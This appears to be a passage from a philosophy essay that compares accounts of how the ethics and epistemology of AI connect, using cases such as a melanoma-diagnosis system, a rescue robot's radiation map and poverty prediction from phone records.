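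Like Ross, Russo and colleagues let laypeople infer reliability from institutions. But Ross is satisfied if the certifiers do their work well, while Russo and colleagues want the people affected to be able to examine what the certificate is based on.

Their disagreement matters less for loans than for tasks like forecasting extreme weather, where an opaque model may save lives that no transparent one could. When a decision can seriously affect people's welfare, Ross permits opaque AI only if no transparent process could perform the task equally well, which includes performing it fairly. The benefits must also exceed both the harm from failure and the harm from leaving the task undone. Loan approval is one of Ross's examples of a decision that needs special attention, because it can be made fairly or unfairly. If a simpler model that the bank can explain would do as well, Ross's test rules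 out the opaque one.

Ross's analogy is weakest on track record. People have had a long time to see whether medical licensing works, while Ross admits that AI's history is short and "checkered". Ross suggests that we might count epochs in place of years. But an epoch is one pass through the same training data, so even a thousand epochs don't show how a network performs on new cases. Ross's better suggestion is in effect a robustness analysis of several models with different designs and different data.

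Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, asks how much weight a user should give to an AI system that is more reliable than the user. Lange rejects the argument that, because mixing in a worse judge's opinion lowers accuracy, the system's output should replace the user's own reasons. A doctor who drops all medical reasoning in favour of an unexplained verdict has no reasons left and no way to notice when the system is wrong. Lange thinks users should defer by default but hold back when the question lies outside the system's validated domain, there are signs of bias or recurring errors, a comparably reliable authority disagrees, or the user has evidence that the system plausibly didn't consider.

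Most of this overlaps with the critical questions, but the talk's list doesn't include the point about new evidence, which is the one a loan applicant needs most. Even an applicant who knows nothing about credit models can know something that the model's data leave out, such as that an unpaid bill on file belongs to a previous tenant, or that a new job starts next month.

Lange thought in 2025 that few existing systems would easily qualify as "artificial epistemic authorities", though some narrow tools for medical imaging came close. More capable models don't automatically qualify, because Lange also requires continuing checks on reliability and some way for users to detect failures.

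Philosophers still disagree about whether the comparison with experts makes sense. Majszak and Sartori (2026), in *AI, Experts, and Epistemic Authority*, defend it against Boisseau's criticism. They say it was meant to prove only that AI can be a source of epistemic authority and trust, not that AI is an expert, and they suggest that one thing may be both a scientific instrument and an expert. Kerasidou and Kerasidou argue that doctors' authority comes from the scientific method behind medical practice, and that medical AI uses a different method.

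Ferrario, Facchini and Termine, in *Experts or Authorities?*, deny that AI systems have the abilities that expertise requires. They think a person who successfully makes a system their own can form a hybrid with it that can be both an expert and an authority. The four questions can then be put to that hybrid. A risk analyst who knows when the score tends to go wrong and can overrule it might be half of such a hybrid, but an employee at the counter who can only read out the result is not.

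## Rival accounts of how ethics and knowledge are connected

By April 2026, OpenAlex, an open index of scholarly work, had recorded 52 citations of the paper, 24 of them in works from 2025. Crossref, which relies on reference lists deposited by publishers, had recorded 40. Neither count separates passing mentions from discussion. A reading list from National University in California includes *Connecting ethics and epistemology of AI* with a one-sentence summary that trust and transparency are key to responsible AI use, which leaves out everything distinctive in the paper.

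A few philosophers have gone further and explained how their own view of the connection differs. They belong to a small circle that includes Russo, who sat on the committee for the doctoral thesis that Pozzi (2024) defended at Delft in April 2024. Durán, who co-supervised the thesis, had helped devise the computational reliabilism that Russo and colleagues started from.

### A patient who refuses blood

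Pozzi and Durán share the paper's aim but list three differences. They study one medical setting, whereas Russo and colleagues consider the whole life of a system. They analyse in detail the approach that both pairs of fields have suffered from, which Russo and colleagues mostly describe in general terms. They also treat epistemology as entirely normative. What a doctor should believe is already a normative question, and they think an ethical feature of the situation can partly determine the answer.

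Pozzi and Durán oppose what they call the "informativeness account", and take the 2016 map by Mittelstadt and colleagues as its clearest example. On this account, findings about knowledge are instrumental to ethics, because they help to identify ethical problems, but also autonomous of it, because ethical conclusions never lead us to reassess the evidence. Pozzi and Durán accept the instrumental part but reject the autonomy. They object that the account lacks a "loop back" from ethics after the system has given its explanation. They don't accuse anyone of believing in value-free science, and Mittelstadt and colleagues could grant that a system's explanation depends on which question people chose to ask.

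Pozzi and Durán imagine a system called med+ML. It examines a picture of a patient's mole and reports an 89% chance of melanoma, because the mole is 98% asymmetrical and 8 mm long. A mole shorter than 6 mm would not count as melanoma. The system recommends chemotherapy and gives a well-structured explanation that fits the rest of medical knowledge. Pozzi and Durán stipulate that the diagnosis is reliable, the treatment is accurate, and the physician cannot confirm, dispute or ignore the output. So far, the physician seems justified in both believing and following the recommendation.

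But chemotherapy often causes anaemia, which doctors may treat with a blood transfusion, and this patient's values absolutely rule out transfusions. Pozzi and Durán argue that on the informativeness account the physician is still justified in going ahead, because the patient's refusal cannot affect the explanation. On their own view, the physician may still believe that chemotherapy is the best treatment biologically, but not that it is the best overall for this patient. Someone has to factor the patient's values into the system so that it can produce a new recommendation, perhaps surgery.

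Pozzi and Durán argue that the physician can't just ignore the machine, because a physician who depends on it may have no alternative in mind, and leaving the cancer untreated also harms the patient. They think such dependence already exists in the United States, where prescription-monitoring programmes score patients' risk of misusing opioids. Physicians can't see how the programmes calculate a score but face pressure to act on it, and some patients have lost their medication or their doctor.

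Pozzi and Durán add that med+ML wrongs the patient as a knower. They take the idea from Miranda Fricker, who distinguishes informants, who tell others something, from sources of information, which others can read something off. A doctor who reads a patient's blood test uses the patient as a source, which is harmless. The wrong is to treat someone as nothing more than a source, which Fricker calls epistemic objectification. When the patient refuses transfusions, the system recommends chemotherapy again, and the patient can only repeat the refusal. Fricker traces this wrong to a listener's prejudice. A machine has no prejudices in that sense, so Pozzi and Durán trace it to a design that cannot take in what the patient says.

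The case is persuasive about how to build such a system, but less so about what justifies belief. "Chemotherapy is the best way to attack this tumour" and "chemotherapy is the best treatment for someone who will not accept blood" are different claims, and a physician can have excellent evidence for the first and none for the second. The patient's refusal changes the question. An allergy to the drug would change the recommendation too, and nobody would say that ethics had then regulated the evidence. Ethics does decide which question the system ought to answer, and a perfect explanation of the wrong answer does not help the physician. Pozzi and Durán also admit that they can't yet say how to formalise a "flexible epistemology", and that some approaches in medical ethics rank physical well-being above personal values.

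Much also depends on the stipulation that the physician cannot intervene. Styger, de Heer Kloots and colleagues (2026) argue that machine learning has not pushed scientists out of research. Russo co-wrote their chapter, *Why Are Human Epistemic Agents Not Displaced in Machine Learning Scientific Inquiries?*, for a volume edited by Durán and Pozzi. In one of their examples, from neuroscience, researchers used to pick features themselves, such as word length and grammatical category, to predict the brain activity of people reading a story. They now get more accurate predictions from the internal states of language models, though they often can't interpret those states. The model now determines the features, but people still choose the texts, the recording conditions, the type of model, its training data and which of its outputs to use.

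Styger and colleagues, writing about laboratories, say that displacement comes in degrees. Applied to the clinic, their point leaves Pozzi and Durán's physician as badly off as before, but it shows that whoever designed med+ML without a way to enter a refusal was never displaced and is still in charge. Russo, Schliesser and Wagemans address that designer.

### From knowledge to duty

Babushkina focuses on the person who has to decide, and asks what a responsible person should do while it is still possible to change course. Much of the ethics of AI is instead about whom to blame after something has gone wrong. Babushkina calls AI a "cognition technology" because it takes over part of the thinking that leads to a decision.

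A would-be owner who relies on the classifier that mistakes snow for wolves can't see the animal and has only a percentage on a screen. For Babushkina, being responsible here means asking whether the percentage is a reason to believe anything. Moral norms about acting on AI therefore rest on epistemic norms about its outputs, a view Babushkina calls "ethics-through-epistemology". Babushkina and Votsis had earlier concluded that before regulating decisions made with AI, we need to understand how a given system generates its output and how that output relates to knowledge. Users are still responsible if they leave this to others. Unless they are deceived or forced, they can seek information, and they may be to blame if they let their own grasp of the situation erode.

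This account gets the order right, since the user needs an answer about the evidence before any answer about duty. But the user also needs to know how much evidence is enough. A 90% chance that an animal is a dog is enough for captioning a photograph but not for letting the animal sleep beside a child. Evaluating reasons to believe doesn't supply that standard unless the evaluation already accounts for what could go wrong.

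Babushkina regards epistemology-cum-ethics as an applied framework and groups it with Mittelstadt and colleagues' map, whereas Pozzi and Durán put the two works on opposite sides. Both groupings make sense, because Babushkina sorts by purpose and Pozzi and Durán sort by the direction of influence. "Applied" is a fair description of the paper's method, since Russo and colleagues write from the designers' perspective, but it understates the thesis. If ethics and epistemology are equally important, an account that grounds one in the other is incomplete at best, so Russo and colleagues have a philosophical disagreement with Babushkina.

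### How much is at stake, and for whom

Schmidt and Blatt's *Responsible Assessment of Beliefs Based on Computational Results* (2026) addresses the standard that Babushkina's user lacks. Like Russo and colleagues, they start from computational reliabilism and conclude that it needs ethics and institutions. They don't cite Russo and colleagues' paper, so the resemblance is not a sign of its influence.

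They make three amendments and illustrate them with KIARA, a German-funded project to develop a rescue robot for hazards such as dirty bombs. An operator steers the robot remotely while AI components recognise objects, open doors and map radiation. Hundreds of developers may have contributed to those components, and nobody can check all their work.

The first amendment makes reliability relative to the person who forms the belief. Suppose the robot's screen shows "door, 100%". A novice may conclude beyond reasonable doubt that the object is a door, while someone who knows the software's limits will look again. The computer has done the same thing in both cases, but only the second person has a reliable way of forming beliefs from it. The amendment addresses a gap in the original theory, which looks only at the computation, and fits the question "transparency for whom?" that Russo and colleagues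 ask about opacity.

Moral stakes help determine how reliable a process must be. Schmidt and Blatt draw on pragmatic encroachment, the idea that practical consequences affect whether someone knows something. In the standard example, you drive past your bank on a Friday, see long queues, and remember that it opens on Saturdays. If missing the deposit would cost you a small fine, most people would say you know that the bank will be open. If missing it would be disastrous, they would say you need to check, even though your memory is just as good.

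Even if encroachment is false, stakes affect how certain someone should be before acting. If entering a contaminated room by mistake is 99 times as bad as staying out of a clean one by mistake, a police officer should enter only if the chance that the room is clean exceeds 99%. A map that is right 95% of the time would be good enough for choosing which room to photograph first, but far too unreliable for deciding to enter. Encroachment goes further by implying that two officers with the same training and the same map could differ in what they know, because one is about to walk in and the other is writing a report. Many epistemologists reject that, and Schmidt and Blatt present their conclusion as conditional on accepting some version of encroachment.

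Even an officer who believes only that the room is 95% likely to be clean may still face the question of how much evidence is enough. Mussgnug and colleagues mention an argument, going back to the philosopher Richard Rudner, that the probability is also a claim somebody accepted on limited evidence. They are right that higher stakes justify more testing before anyone announces the 95%, but that doesn't make the stakes part of what the tests found.

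Schmidt and Blatt have a better way to bring harm into reliabilism than the clause in Russo and colleagues' slides. They consider the harm an error would do in the particular use, so harm elsewhere doesn't undermine a well-supported belief about one patient.

The last amendment concerns people who can't assess any of this themselves, which is nearly everyone. Schmidt and Blatt think they must rely on certifiers, institutions that test systems against recognised standards while experts and the public monitor them. They limit this claim to liberal democracies, where free speech lets people expose bad certifiers. Certifiers need a "construction model" from the developers, which describes the system's main components and their interactions, the design choices, the problems the developers expect and what they have done about them.

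The robot's radiation map illustrates all three amendments. Its current version is meant for radiation from solid objects, so it may mislead in a laboratory where the contamination isn't solid. Gamma rays can also mask alpha or beta rays, and the map doesn't show this. An officer who hasn't learned these limits may trust a reassuring map too readily, even if the sensor works well. A certifier therefore has to check the officer's training as well as the robot. Schmidt and Blatt use the project as an illustration. They report no error rates for the map and no trials with officers, so the project shows what an assessment should cover but doesn't test whether such assessments work.

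### Before anyone designs anything

Mussgnug, Leonelli and Vallor agree that ethics and epistemology belong together, but they decline to offer a framework for connecting them in scientific research that uses AI, because they think the connections there depend too much on local history, politics and practice. They instead borrow the image of a "tangle" from Nancy Cartwright and colleagues. On this view, a scientific result is reliable for a given purpose when many methods, findings, instruments and assumptions support it and constrain one another. Mussgnug and colleagues stress that moral considerations and institutional incentives are also part of the tangle. Anyone who adds an AI tool has to fit it in without weakening the rest, and they say "there is no blueprint" for doing this.

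Their example is the use of AI to estimate poverty in the Global South from satellite images and mobile-phone records. Phone records can reveal where people go, whom they talk to and perhaps their politics or religion, and they are hard to anonymise. Developers tend to acknowledge the risk and answer that better-targeted aid outweighs it. This defence depends on a claim about accuracy that the evidence doesn't support. Aid programmes have rarely used the predictions, and when they did, the predictions did not significantly outperform simple targeting by category. Meanwhile, researchers in the Global North gain skills they can take into industry.

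Mussgnug and colleagues also look at what happens before design. Only some countries have public computing infrastructure suited to developing advanced AI, and many low- and middle-income countries have none suited to AI. People there may have little say over models of their lives that are built elsewhere. Russo and colleagues' complaint that auditors arrive too late also applies to a framework that begins with the designers, because somebody has already decided by then who gets to design.

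### What the paper can say in reply

The accounts differ on three points:

| Account | Which way does the dependence run? | Are "epistemic" and "normative" separate? | Is there a general framework? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russo and colleagues | Both matter equally at every stage | Yes, as labels for aspects of a system | Yes, for designers and assessors |
| Pozzi and Durán | Both ways, with stress on ethics regulating knowledge | No, epistemology is itself normative | A principle, but no worked-out method |
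| Babushkina | Ethics rests on epistemology | Two kinds of norm, one grounded in the other | A theory of responsible decisions |
| Schmidt and Blatt | Moral stakes set the standard of reliability | Not fully, if encroachment is right | An amended theory, applied case by case |
| Mussgnug and colleagues | Both ways, differently in each setting | Intertwined in practice | No |

Two things can be equally important without either depending on the other, so giving ethics and epistemology "equal importance" leaves open how they are connected. According to the published abstract of *Connecting ethics and epistemology of AI*, designers should build values into the whole process, from design to assessment. This supports a more definite answer, in which ethics at the design stage influences what anyone can later know. Whoever collected the pictures of wolves had to decide how varied the collection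 needed to be, and should have considered what people would do with the classifier. Once the classifier exists, its user is in the position that Babushkina describes and has to find out how far to trust the output before deciding what to do. The direction of dependence therefore differs between designers and users, which seems a better reading of the paper than a general claim about equality.

Pozzi and Durán object to separating "epistemic" from "normative", and they are right about the words, since norms of evidence are norms. Russo and colleagues already half concede this in their abstract, where they call values "epistemic and non-epistemic", and they could restate their distinction as one between epistemic and ethical norms. They have good reason to keep it in that form, because Pozzi and Durán rely on it themselves. Pozzi and Durán say that the physician is epistemically justified in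 believing the recommendation pertinent but not morally justified in carrying it out, which they could not say if the two kinds of justification were the same.

Helen Longino, whom Mussgnug and colleagues cite, poses a deeper challenge. Scientists sometimes have to trade one epistemic value against another, such as simplicity against accuracy, and Longino argues that they can't do so without social or political judgements. This shows that the two kinds of value mix in practice, but it is still useful to ask which kind a failure involves. If the radiation map misses contamination, engineers have to improve it or narrow its use. But a better map is not the remedy if a commander knows about the gap and sends an officer in without a warning.

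The third point depends largely on what people expect of a framework. Russo and colleagues offer questions to ask at each stage rather than a blueprint, and Styger and colleagues treat even the desirable amount of transparency as a choice that depends on context. The questions would probably have helped with med+ML, because a designer who had to ask whose values a treatment recommendation must respect would likely have thought of refusals. They would also have prompted the robot's designers to ask what an officer knows about radiation, but answering them would not have established whether 95% or 99% was good enough. They help least with the poverty predictions, because a designer could answer every question conscientiously and still be working on a project that the people in the phone records had no chance to turn down.
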